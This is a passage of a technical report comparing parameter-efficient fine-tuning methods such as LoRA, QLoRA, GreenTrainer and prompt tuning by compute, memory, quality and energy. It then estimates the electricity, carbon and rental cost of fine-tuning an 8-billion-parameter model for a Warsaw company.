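Quantisation does not reduce the arithmetic below LoRA's two-thirds of full fine-tuning. Restoring the quantised weights adds work to every forward and backward pass, and once more if the software recomputes activations. The addition is tiny in FLOP, at a few operations per weight, compared with 4,096 for running a 2,048-token sequence through that weight. It still takes time, most noticeably when each pass covers few tokens. Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA was no slower than full fine-tuning in 16 bits, but full fine-tuning does 50% more arithmetic. Compared with LoRA on 16-bit weights, restoring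 the weights is only extra work, so a company whose chip has room for the 16-bit weights has little reason to quantise them.

On small cards too, much of the memory goes to things other than weights. In Avinash's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, peak use was between 6.2 and 8.1 GB, although the weights would take only 3 GB even in 16 bits. Avinash credits paged optimisers with a 25 per cent gain in speed, but the faster run also used twice the batch size and four times the sequence length, and either change could account for the gain.

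### Training only part of the model

A method can save more than a third of the arithmetic only by shortening the backward pass. The gradient needs to travel from the output to the earliest weight that the optimiser changes, and no further. If the company trained only the last 8 of the 32 layers, the backward pass could stop after a quarter of the model. The work would fall to about 3 FLOP per parameter per token, half of the 6 that full fine-tuning takes. A method that runs every token through the whole model can save at most two-thirds, because the forward pass alone takes 2 FLOP.

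Always training only the last layers is simple but often lowers accuracy. In tests by Huang and colleagues on summarising dialogues, the model FLAN-T5 had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2 when they trained only its last two layers and 46.5 when they trained the whole model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

Huang and colleagues developed GreenTrainer to choose better, during training, which parts of a model to train. It selects individual tensors, each of which is a weight matrix or list of numbers inside a layer. The developer sets a compute budget, such as 50 per cent of the FLOP of full fine-tuning, and the software then works in three stages.

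1. Before training, it counts two costs for each tensor: the FLOP for computing the tensor's own gradient, and the FLOP for passing the gradient through to earlier tensors.
2. During training, it estimates how much the loss would rise if the latest change to each tensor were undone. To do so, it multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's gradient and adds up the results.
3. It then looks for the set of tensors with the greatest total importance that fits the budget. An early tensor is expensive even if it is small, because choosing it means carrying the gradient back through everything after it.

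Checking every combination of tensors would be impossible, since a model with 2.7 billion parameters has 515 of them. GreenTrainer builds an approximate solution from smaller versions of the problem, which adds less than 1 per cent to the running time with suitable settings.

The results on dialogue summaries depend heavily on the model.

| Method | FLOP saved, OPT-2.7B | Score, OPT-2.7B | FLOP saved, FLAN-T5-3B | Score, FLAN-T5-3B |
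|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | 23.6 | – | 46.5 |
| LoRA | 33% | 23.8 | 33% | 44.7 |
| GreenTrainer, 50% budget | 50% | 21.4 | 43% | 46.2 |
| GreenTrainer, 40% budget | 61% | 17.9 | 54% | 46.0 |
| GreenTrainer, 34–36% budget | 65% | 15.7 | 61% | 42.7 |

Huang and colleagues claim a saving of up to 64 per cent without noticeable loss of accuracy. That holds for FLAN-T5 on a second task, summarising scientific papers, but they describe this task as trivial for the model, and training only its last two layers did just as well. On the same task with a similar budget, OPT-2.7B's score fell from 32.9 to 4.1. A saving of about half, with a small to moderate loss of accuracy, is better supported.

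Huang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method, which might have lowered LoRA's score. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning.

GreenTrainer also needs memory for its estimates, because it must keep the previous weights alongside the current gradients. For OPT-2.7B this took 10.8 GB, or 5.5 GB when the software ignored early tensors that could not fit the budget. GreenTrainer saves computation, but a company short of memory would not choose it first.

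Other methods shorten the backward pass in different ways. In *DropBP*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2024) run every layer in the forward pass but skip some at random in the backward pass. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so the gradient always has a direct path around a skipped layer. Skipping a layer also avoids storing its activations, which LoRA still has to store. *AdaGradSelect* (2025) selects whole blocks of layers by the size of their gradients. On models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, it made training about 12 per cent faster and used 35 per cent less memory, with nearly the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

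### Prompt tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, the method that trains the fewest parameters. A developer normally steers a model by writing instructions in front of the input, and the model converts each token of those instructions into a list of numbers. Prompt tuning trains such lists directly instead of deriving them from words, and leaves the model itself unchanged. For the example model, a trained prompt 20 tokens long would have 81,920 parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as a LoRA at rank 16.

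This hardly reduces the arithmetic compared with LoRA. The trained numbers sit in front of the first layer, so the gradient must pass back through the entire model to reach them, and about 4 of the 6 FLOP remain. It needs memory for the 16 GB of weights plus activations, and LoRA needs only 0.7 GB more.

Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched the quality of full fine-tuning only once models had billions of parameters. The review *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts that point at about 10 billion, slightly above the size of the example model. It adds that the trained prompt slows the model down, because the model has to process the extra tokens with every request. For the Warsaw company, prompt tuning would save a little memory during training but make every later use somewhat slower.

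### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The original papers reported no loss of quality. Hu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, averaged 87.2 on a set of short language tests with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues object that such tests are easy for modern models, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Dettmers and colleagues tested QLoRA on a harder multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Averaged over LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, QLoRA scored 53.1 per cent and LoRA with 16-bit weights scored 53.0, so storing the weights in 4 bits evidently did no harm there. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also reports no loss from 4-bit weights. At the largest sizes, however, Dettmers and colleagues had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison, because training one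 would have taken more than a server full of chips. Their claim that QLoRA preserves the quality of full fine-tuning at 65 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation from smaller models.

Thinking Machines tested this more systematically. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates for each, and compared the losses on one instruction dataset and one reasoning dataset. High-rank LoRA learned as much per step as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA did too at first, but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came earlier at lower ranks.

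It found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two main conditions. One is that the corrections cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying corrections only to the attention matrices worked less well than applying them only to the feed-forward matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when it covered every linear layer. The early practice of adapting only two attention matrices may explain some of LoRA's poor results.

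The adapter also has to be large enough for what it must learn, which Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate. Earlier research found that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of new information per token. The Warsaw company's 100 million tokens would then hold about 100 million bits. A rank-16 LoRA with 42 million parameters could store only 84 million, but rank 32 would be enough. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes the adapter must memorise the whole dataset, and learning general patterns takes less capacity. But Polish is not among the model's supported languages, so each token may contain more new information than usual.

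Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because the score for an answer carries only about 1 bit, however long the answer is. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each came to 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning.

### When it falls short

Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on harder material, programming and mathematics. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, searching for the best learning rate each time. One of their datasets, with 103 million tokens of maths questions and answers, is almost exactly the size of the Warsaw company's.

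| Training data | Best LoRA result | Best full fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions, 103 million tokens | 63.4% (rank 256, 8 passes) | 64.2% (4 passes) |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | 49.8% (rank 256, 4 passes) | 49.7% (8 passes) |
| Maths web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% (rank 256) | 29.3% |
| Program code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4% (rank 256) | 26.3% |

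The percentages are shares of test problems solved. LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256 on the two smaller datasets but fell clearly behind on the two larger ones. On program code, it needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the result of full fine-tuning with 4 billion. This shortfall is expected from Thinking Machines' estimate, because 20 billion tokens hold many times more information than a rank-256 LoRA can store.

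The estimate fits the programming questions less well. A rank-64 LoRA should have more than four times the capacity that 73 million tokens require, yet it solved only 41.7 per cent of the problems after four passes, and rank 16 solved 35.8 per cent. Part of the disagreement may arise because Thinking Machines compared the loss on text, while Biderman and colleagues counted working programs, and a small difference in loss can decide whether a program runs.

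Slower learning can also cancel the saving in computation. On the maths questions, full fine-tuning reached 64.1 per cent after two passes, while LoRA at rank 256 needed eight passes to reach 63.4 per cent. Each LoRA pass takes three-quarters of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning pass, so the eight passes required about three times as much computation in total. LoRA at rank 64 reached 62.4 per cent after four passes, and a developer content with that result could have stopped there.

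Research from 2026 is similarly divided. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow multi-step procedures such as handling an insurance claim. Another AI model graded the results, and full fine-tuning beat LoRA on every criterion. On insurance claims, LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10 for completing the task, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines' account, since the 2,700 training conversations should fit easily into an adapter of that size. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 barely narrowed the gap, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. The cause could be a poorly chosen learning rate or, as the title proposes, something about procedures that low-rank corrections fail to capture.

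*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in image models, and no benefit from ranks above 4. In single training runs, LoRA had appeared to match full fine-tuning only in larger models, but this pattern disappeared when the experimenters repeated every run three times with different random starting points. Many published comparisons rest on single runs, so they may be misleading in the same way.

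A higher rank is not always better. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught a small Gemma model to use software tools and got the best results at rank 32 and slightly worse ones at rank 64. Large adapters can also memorise a small dataset instead of learning from it. In *S0 Tuning* (2026), which used very little training data, training with LoRA at rank 64 lowered the model's average accuracy by 15.5 percentage points.

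### Forgetting, and the cost of choosing settings

Full fine-tuning makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities. In the study by Biderman and colleagues, a model fully fine-tuned on programming questions scored 41.4 per cent on tests of common sense and general knowledge, while one trained with LoRA at rank 64 scored 50.9 per cent. On maths, the difference almost disappeared. LoRA limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. In the experiments on software tools, Gemma kept about 80 per cent of its original score on general knowledge questions, and a Qwen model of similar size kept only 61 per cent. A company that wants its model to rank CVs and also answer ordinary questions should test both abilities after training.

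LoRA is also harder to set up well. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that it is particularly sensitive to the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues recommend applying LoRA to all layers, using rank 256 if memory allows, setting α to twice the rank, and trying several learning rates. Thinking Machines got good results with α fixed at 32, so the advice on α is less settled. In some of Thinking Machines' experiments, larger batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

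If the Warsaw company trained on its full dataset twice to compare two learning rates, it would use 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, more than a single run of full fine-tuning. It can avoid most of this computation by comparing settings on a small sample first. It could reasonably start with a rank of 32 or 64 on all layers and a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

The table compares the methods for one pass over the company's 100 million tokens, without checkpointing in the FLOP count.

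| Method | Memory before activations | FLOP | Quality compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 4.8 × 10^18 | – |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 17 GB | 3.2 × 10^18 | Often equal on small and medium datasets; lower on very large ones and on some programming and procedural tasks |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 5 to 6 GB | 3.2 × 10^18, plus restoring the weights | About the same as LoRA |
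| GreenTrainer, 50% budget | 16 GB, plus the selected weights' training data and the importance estimates | 2.4 × 10^18 | From nearly equal to clearly lower, depending on the model |
| Prompt tuning | 16 GB | 3.2 × 10^18, plus the prompt's own tokens | Usually lower below about 10 billion parameters |

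## From computation to electricity, carbon and money

Full fine-tuning on the Warsaw company's 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. On H100 chips, this takes a little over three chip-hours, uses about 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and costs about $10 in rent. Several of the numbers behind these estimates are uncertain.

### The conversion formulas

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

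kilowatt-hours = chip-hours × chip power in kilowatts × server overhead × PUE

kilograms of carbon dioxide = kilowatt-hours × grid intensity

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Server overhead accounts for the server's other parts, such as its main processors, memory and fans. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so it includes cooling and power distribution losses. Grid intensity is the carbon dioxide that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour.

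For the example, the steps are as follows.

1. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. At a utilisation of about 40 per cent, one chip completes 4 × 10^14 per second and needs 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours.
2. At its rated maximum of 700 watts, the chip uses 2.3 kWh in that time.
3. A server overhead of 1.4 raises this to 3.3 kWh.
4. A PUE of 1.2, assumed here for a fairly efficient data centre, raises it to 3.9 kWh.
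5. At Germany's grid intensity of 0.38 kilograms per kWh, the run causes 1.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide.
6. At $2.95 per chip-hour, it costs $9.80.

The job does not fit in the memory of one H100, so the company would rent four for about 50 minutes. Total chip-hours stay nearly the same, because the four chips lose only a few per cent of their time to communication.

The overhead of 1.4 comes from metered servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed the power draw of servers with eight H100s during training. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, but the most demanding run averaged 7.79 kilowatts, or 76 per cent of the rating. That is 0.97 kilowatts per chip, 1.4 times the chip's own rating of 700 watts. Using the server's rating instead would give an estimate of 5.1 kWh for the company's job. On average, estimates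 based on the server's rating differed from the metered energy by 37 per cent, and estimates based on the chips' ratings alone differed by 27 per cent.

### Utilisation, chip and country

The 40 per cent utilisation is probably the least certain input. Meta's 1.46 million chip-hours for pretraining the example model imply utilisation of only about 14 per cent under the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or slightly more with attention included. At 14 per cent, the company's job would take nearly 10 chip-hours and cost $29. Electricity use would rise less than the running time, because a chip draws less power while it waits for data.

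The next table compares different chips, all at about 40 per cent utilisation. The electricity figures cover only the chip and assume it draws Nvidia's rated maximum power.

| Chip | Peak speed, trillion FLOP per second | Chip-hours | Electricity | Price per hour | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 10.6 | 4.2 kWh | $1.38 | $15 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.3 | 2.3 kWh | $2.95 | $10 |
| H200 | 990 | 3.3 | 2.3 kWh | $6.88 | $23 |
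| B200 | 2,250 | 1.5 | 1.5 kWh | $9.52 | $14 |

The A100 price is the rental company Massed Compute's list price on 8 October, as reported in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The others are market estimates for 28 November from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). The A100 is the cheapest per hour but not for the whole job. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory, so a single H200 could barely hold the full fine-tuning job.

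A newer chip saves electricity only if the work keeps it busy. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) reports tests of trained models on three generations of Nvidia chips at German universities. The newest chip, the H100, was more efficient than the older ones for models that wrote long answers, but not for models that produced a single token per text. Fine-tuning in tiny batches could similarly leave a fast chip underused.

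Location changes emissions far more than it changes electricity use. The same 3.9 kWh would produce about 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.05 kilograms per kWh, a plausible figure for a country that relies on nuclear or hydroelectric power. At 0.6 kilograms per kWh, an assumed value for a coal-heavy grid such as Poland's, it would produce 2.3 kilograms. The relevant location is that of the chips, so the German figure applies to a company in Warsaw that rents chips in a German data centre.

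Estimated emissions also depend on the method of carbon accounting. Newkirk and colleagues give an average intensity of 0.428 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for the grid that supplies Iowa, but 0.806 if one counts only the power stations that adjust their output to demand. The company's run would cause 1.7 kilograms of emissions using the first figure and 3.1 using the second. Neither estimate includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware. They cite a study of Google's AI chips in which operation accounted for 90 per cent of lifetime emissions, or 70 per cent after counting purchases of carbon-free power.

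### Rent, electricity and staff

Prices for the same chip vary widely between sellers. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the company's job would cost $9 to $12. Spheron, which rents out chips itself, lists competitors' hourly prices as $2.87 to $3.31 for Scaleway (which has H100s in Warsaw), about $6.88 for Amazon and about $12.29 for Microsoft. At Microsoft's price, the job would cost $41.

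The smallest number of chips a seller rents can affect the cost more than the hourly price. Amazon charges $55 an hour for a server with eight H100s. Full fine-tuning can use all eight and finish in about 25 minutes, for $23. A LoRA run that used only one of the eight for 2.2 hours would cost about $120, although it needs a third less computation than full fine-tuning. The same LoRA run would cost $6.60 from a seller that rents single chips at $2.95 an hour.

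Some companies offer fine-tuning as a hosted service and charge by the token instead of the hour. Customers can compare these prices with a baseline of 10 cents per million tokens, or $10 for 100 million. Anything above that pays for convenience, unused capacity and the seller's profit.

At an assumed 20 cents per kWh, the 3.9 kWh of electricity costs 78 cents, or 8 per cent of the $9.80 rent, and the seller normally includes it in the hourly price. Most of the remainder pays for the hardware, the building and the seller's other costs. A company that rents chips therefore saves money mainly by using fewer chip-hours, and a change that saved electricity but took longer would increase its bill.

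Staff time costs far more than the rent or the electricity. If an engineer costs the company $50 an hour, which is also an assumption, 12 minutes of work costs as much as the run. Two weeks spent collecting CVs, removing personal data and testing the result would cost $4,000, while ten trial runs on the full dataset would add only about $100. At this scale, the company has little financial reason to economise on computation.

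### Why FLOP alone predicts energy poorly

Estimating electricity use starts from FLOP, but a chip also uses energy to move numbers between its memory and its calculating units. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language-model training and use, gives the energy of individual operations on an A100. One FLOP in a 16-bit matrix multiplication takes 0.70 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Moving one byte to or from the chip's main memory takes about 105 picojoules, so fetching a single 16-bit weight uses as much energy as 300 matrix-multiplication FLOP. Arithmetic outside the matrix units also takes more energy, at about 13 picojoules per FLOP.

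The company's 4.8 × 10^18 operations would use 0.93 kWh at 0.70 picojoules each. An A100 running at its full rated power would use 4.2 kWh for the job, so the matrix arithmetic accounts for less than a quarter of that. The rest goes to moving data, other arithmetic and keeping the chip running.

The optimiser can account for a much larger share of the energy than of the FLOPs. For each parameter, one update reads and writes about 28 bytes: the gradient, the 32-bit copy, Adam's two averages and the new 16-bit parameter. For 8 billion parameters, this is 224 GB per step, which takes about 23 joules to move on an A100. Over the company's 3,125 steps, the total is only 0.02 kWh. If the company updated the model after every sequence of 2,048 tokens, the updates would take about 49,000 steps and use 0.32 kWh. They would add 0.1 per cent to the FLOP count, but their memory traffic would use a third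 as much energy as all the matrix arithmetic.

Very small batches also leave the chip underused. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports power and utilisation for almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of chip. On an A100, training on one sequence at a time achieved 0.4 per cent utilisation and drew 189 watts. With batches of 128 sequences, it achieved 28.1 per cent and drew 307 watts. The same number of FLOP would therefore take about 70 times as long and use roughly 40 times as much energy with one sequence at a time as with 128.

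That ratio is probably too high for the company's job. Enskat and Wiesner used models of at most about 3 billion parameters and switched off faster attention methods such as FlashAttention. They also found no difference between sequence lengths of 512 and 2,048 tokens, which is surprising because a sequence four times as long should give the chip much more work to do in parallel.

Enskat and Wiesner could nevertheless predict power well from utilisation once they accounted for the chip, number format and batch size. Fitting one straight line per chip gave an average error of between 3.5 and 14 per cent, while fitting a separate line for each combination of the three reduced it to about 1 per cent. A developer who has calibrated a chip this way can estimate its power draw from how many tokens it processes per second.

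Spreading a job over more chips can also use more energy for similar work. In the measurements that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA to a set quality used 3.4 kWh on one server and 12.1 kWh on 64 servers. The 64-server run finished in about two minutes instead of half an hour.

### A scaling model for fine-tuning energy

In June 2026, Zoubeirou a Mayaki combined computation, memory traffic and the losses from parallel work in one equation:

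energy = constant × C^0.20 × M^0.10 × η^−1.06 × Ψ

C is the total computation in FLOP. M is memory traffic, estimated as batch size × sequence length × model width × number of layers. The efficiency η is the speedup from using several chips divided by the number of chips, so it equals 1 if four chips are four times as fast as one. Ψ is a separate factor for each way of dividing the work.

To fit the equation, Zoubeirou a Mayaki fine-tuned 410 configurations of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a server with eight RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards. The configurations had 2 to 12 layers and widths of 128 to 1,280. Each trained for five passes over its data and used between about 0.001 and 0.1 kWh. The efficiencies came from curves fitted to previously published timings.

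The exponents show that, with the other quantities unchanged, doubling the computation raised energy use by about 15 per cent, doubling the memory traffic raised it by 7 per cent, and doubling the efficiency cut it by about half. Using more chips shortened the runs but increased the total energy, and for small and medium-sized models a single chip used the least. Sharding the model's data used less energy than tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations within each layer.

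The equation explains about 85 per cent of the variation in energy, compared with 78 per cent for computation and memory traffic alone. The paper gives the typical error as 0.385 kWh, which cannot be right if the runs used at most about 0.1 kWh. The figure is probably on the regression's logarithmic scale, in which case a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.5.

The exponent for computation is below the range of 0.5 to 1 that the paper's own theory predicts. It also doesn't describe what happens when a developer adds data. A second identical pass through the dataset uses as much energy as the first, so it doubles the total, whereas the exponent implies an increase of only 15 per cent. The exponent may be low partly because small models left the cards underused, so a larger model could do more arithmetic for little extra power.

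The factors for parallel work are also hard to interpret. In this equation, sharding multiplies energy by about 220 before the efficiency term is applied. In a simpler model from the same paper, which adds the effects instead of multiplying them, an average training step with sharding uses about 2.5 times as much energy as one on a single card. The published equation also leaves out the averages that Zoubeirou a Mayaki subtracted from the inputs before fitting, so readers can't simply insert the numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model.

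A test on larger models gave very uneven results. For GPT-3, the equation gave 17 megawatt-hours with sharding and 696 with tensor parallelism, while the published figure is 1,287. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents these estimates as rough checks, because the original training used different hardware. The experiments support the point that efficiency matters as much as FLOP, but the chain of conversion is the better method of calculation for the Warsaw company.

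### Measuring the electricity

Nvidia chips have a built-in power sensor that software can read during training. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), a developer can read a running total of energy before and after the job, or repeatedly sample the power averaged over one second and add up the readings. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that the running total is available on data-centre chips but missing from the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own.

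The sensor itself is imperfect. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips, some of them with an external meter. They found an error of about 5 per cent in either direction, whereas Nvidia's documentation states 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power for only a quarter of the running time. Repeated runs of the same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. These gaps should mostly average out over a training run of several hours, but they can make a test of a few seconds unreliable.

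Infrequent sampling adds another error. Dwyer (2026), in *Revisiting Training Scale*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model 150 times and read the chip's power once a minute, so a short run could have very few readings. Dwyer combined the readings as a root mean square, which gives high values extra weight and is never below their mean.

CodeCarbon, a free program, estimates the energy the whole computer uses. It reads the chip's sensor and a similar one in the main processor, and adds a flat 0.375 watts per gigabyte of memory in use, according to Zschache and Hartwig. It leaves out losses in the power supply, as well as fans and other parts that have no sensor.

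A meter between the computer and the wall socket includes all of these. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used one that cost under €10, with a camera to record its display, and ran 50 trained models on a workstation with an RTX 4090. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, by up to 40 per cent. Estimates from a fixed power figure were too high for small models and too low for large ones. Part of that error came from the figure in the calculator Fischer tested, which lists the card at 300 watts, while Nvidia rates it at 450. With the largest models, the workstation drew up to 534 watts.

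Results were somewhat better for training in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), which compared several programs with wall meters on three machines. CodeCarbon reported 80 to 102 per cent of the metered energy, and CarbonTracker, a similar program, reported 64 to 85 per cent. Two others reported as little as 13 per cent, but they are designed to estimate only the training program's energy, so a wall meter, which measures the whole machine, is not a fair test of them.

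The chip's sensor is more reliable for comparing two runs than for measuring the computer's total electricity use. Enskat and Wiesner checked two kinds of chip against external meters and found that the sensor and meter readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant difference due to the power drawn by the rest of the computer. A company can use the sensor to check whether LoRA saves electricity on its own server, as long as it also accounts for that constant draw, because a slower run keeps the rest of the computer on for longer.

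Precise measurement requires better equipment than Fischer's. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* describes a calibrated laboratory meter on a server with four H100s. The meter is accurate to 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of the measuring range.

 

*Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) took meter readings every tenth of a second, often enough to follow the chips as they switched between high and low power.

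A company that rents chips usually cannot install a meter. It can read the chip's sensor, but it has to ask the data centre's operator for the server's consumption and the PUE, or estimate them. Multiplying the sensor reading by the overhead of 1.4 would underestimate the server's consumption, because that factor is based on the chip's rated power and the sensor normally records less. If the chips averaged 600 watts in a server drawing 0.97 kilowatts per chip, the right factor would be 1.6. The EU is still looking for an official method, so two companies can report different figures for the same run depending on where they measure. For the Warsaw company's job, the chip alone would account for 2.0 kWh at 600 watts, the server for 3.2 and the whole data centre for 3.9.

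## What measurements of fine-tuning energy show

LoRA cuts the memory needed to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter example model from 128 GB to about 17 GB, but cuts the arithmetic by only a third. Measured electricity savings range from nothing to more than half. In the experiments below, the number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of how much electricity a run uses. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the common claim that training over 100 times fewer parameters substantially reduces both compute and memory use.

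### One graphics card, four models, six tasks

Akhmetzhanov and Park (2026) ran the cleanest comparison in *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs*. They fine-tuned four models of 1.1 to 1.7 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 gaming card and calculated each run's energy by multiplying its time by its average power. Three tasks came from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and three from LaMP, which tests how well a model adapts to a particular user. These are the results for Qwen3, a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters, with energy in watt-hours (Wh).

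| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA | Score, full | Score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a text positive or negative? | 291 | 129 | 214 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 1,107 | 677 | 1,030 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 48 | 20 | 33 | 0.903 | 0.795 |
| LaMP-1: which paper would an author cite? | 366 | 210 | 264 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
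| LaMP-2: which tag suits a film? | 343 | 214 | 249 | 0.723 | 0.579 |
| LaMP-3: how will a user rate a product? (score is the error, so lower is better) | 1,802 | 1,115 | 1,318 | 0.626 | 0.631 |

LoRA used less energy than full fine-tuning in every case. It saved 37 to 58 per cent for the two transformers, Qwen3 and TinyLlama, and 11 to 30 per cent for two models based on Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention.

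For the transformers, the energy saving was larger than the saving in arithmetic, which Akhmetzhanov and Park put at a third. Part of the difference probably comes from the optimiser, which in the GLUE tests updated all 1.7 billion parameters after every 32 short texts in full fine-tuning, but only 6.4 million with LoRA. The largest energy saving, 58 per cent on STS-B, may have another cause. Full fine-tuning almost filled the card's memory in that run and drew only 229 watts on average, compared with 367 for LoRA, so the card probably spent much of the time waiting.

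On four of the six tasks, Qwen3 did about as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. It did clearly worse on STS-B and LaMP-2, so part of the energy saving came with a loss of quality. The learning rate may explain this, because Akhmetzhanov and Park used the same one for both methods, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Akhmetzhanov and Park also tested LoRA+, a variant that trains the matrix B at 16 times the learning rate of A. On LaMP-2, LoRA+ raised Qwen3's score from 0.579 to 0.699, close to full fine-tuning, and used 217 Wh, compared with 214 Wh for LoRA.

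LoRA+ does the same arithmetic as LoRA, so any difference in energy between them is a rough measure of the noise in the measurements. In 23 of the 24 pairs of runs, the two were within 6 per cent of each other. In the remaining pair, LoRA+ took 78 minutes and LoRA took 45, and their energy use differed by 21 per cent. Something unrelated to the method must have slowed the computer. Akhmetzhanov and Park ran each configuration only once, so any single figure in their tables could be quite inaccurate, but noise of this size can't explain a saving that appears in all 24 comparisons.

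### QLoRA uses more electricity than LoRA

In the same tests, QLoRA used 16 to 76 per cent more energy than LoRA but 4 to 31 per cent less than full fine-tuning. Akhmetzhanov and Park could run it only on the two transformers. For TinyLlama on SST-2, QLoRA cut peak memory from 16.5 GB to 4.2 GB but raised energy use from 84 Wh to 147 Wh, compared with 178 Wh for full fine-tuning.

The extra energy goes into restoring the 4-bit weights, which uses the most energy per token when each pass covers few tokens. QLoRA's extra energy was 52 to 76 per cent on the GLUE tasks, which had at most 128 tokens per text, and 16 to 30 per cent on the LaMP tasks, which had up to 512. Text length may not fully explain the difference, because the card processed 32 texts at a time in the GLUE runs and 4 in the LaMP runs.

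*Tu(r)ning AI Green* (2025), which tested energy-saving techniques alone and in combination, found a similar trade-off. Quantisation saved 5 per cent of the energy but made the run 46.9 per cent longer, so average power must have fallen by about 35 per cent, which suggests that the hardware was often idle. Removing 16 layers saved 68.4 per cent of the energy with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike quantisation, removing a layer eliminates its computation from both the forward and the backward pass.

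### A test in which LoRA saved nothing

Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026), in *EURO-5K*, trained models to find sentences in EU laws that oblige someone to report to an authority. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and on a version of BERT specialised in legal text. LoRA trained 2.3 per cent of the parameters. With either method, five runs from different random starting points used a total of 0.065 to 0.076 kWh, or about 0.014 kWh per run. Koniaris and colleagues explain that the calculations in LoRA's adapters lengthened training, which cancelled the energy saving from training fewer parameters.

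LoRA also scored lower. Ordinary BERT reached an F1 score of 0.865 with full fine-tuning and 0.773 with LoRA. F1 combines the share of obligations found with the share of findings that are right, and here a finding is right only if the model marks exactly where the obligation starts and ends. The paper's separate counts of correctly flagged sentences work out at about 0.92 for full fine-tuning and 0.91 for LoRA, so LoRA's weakness seems to be in marking the boundaries.

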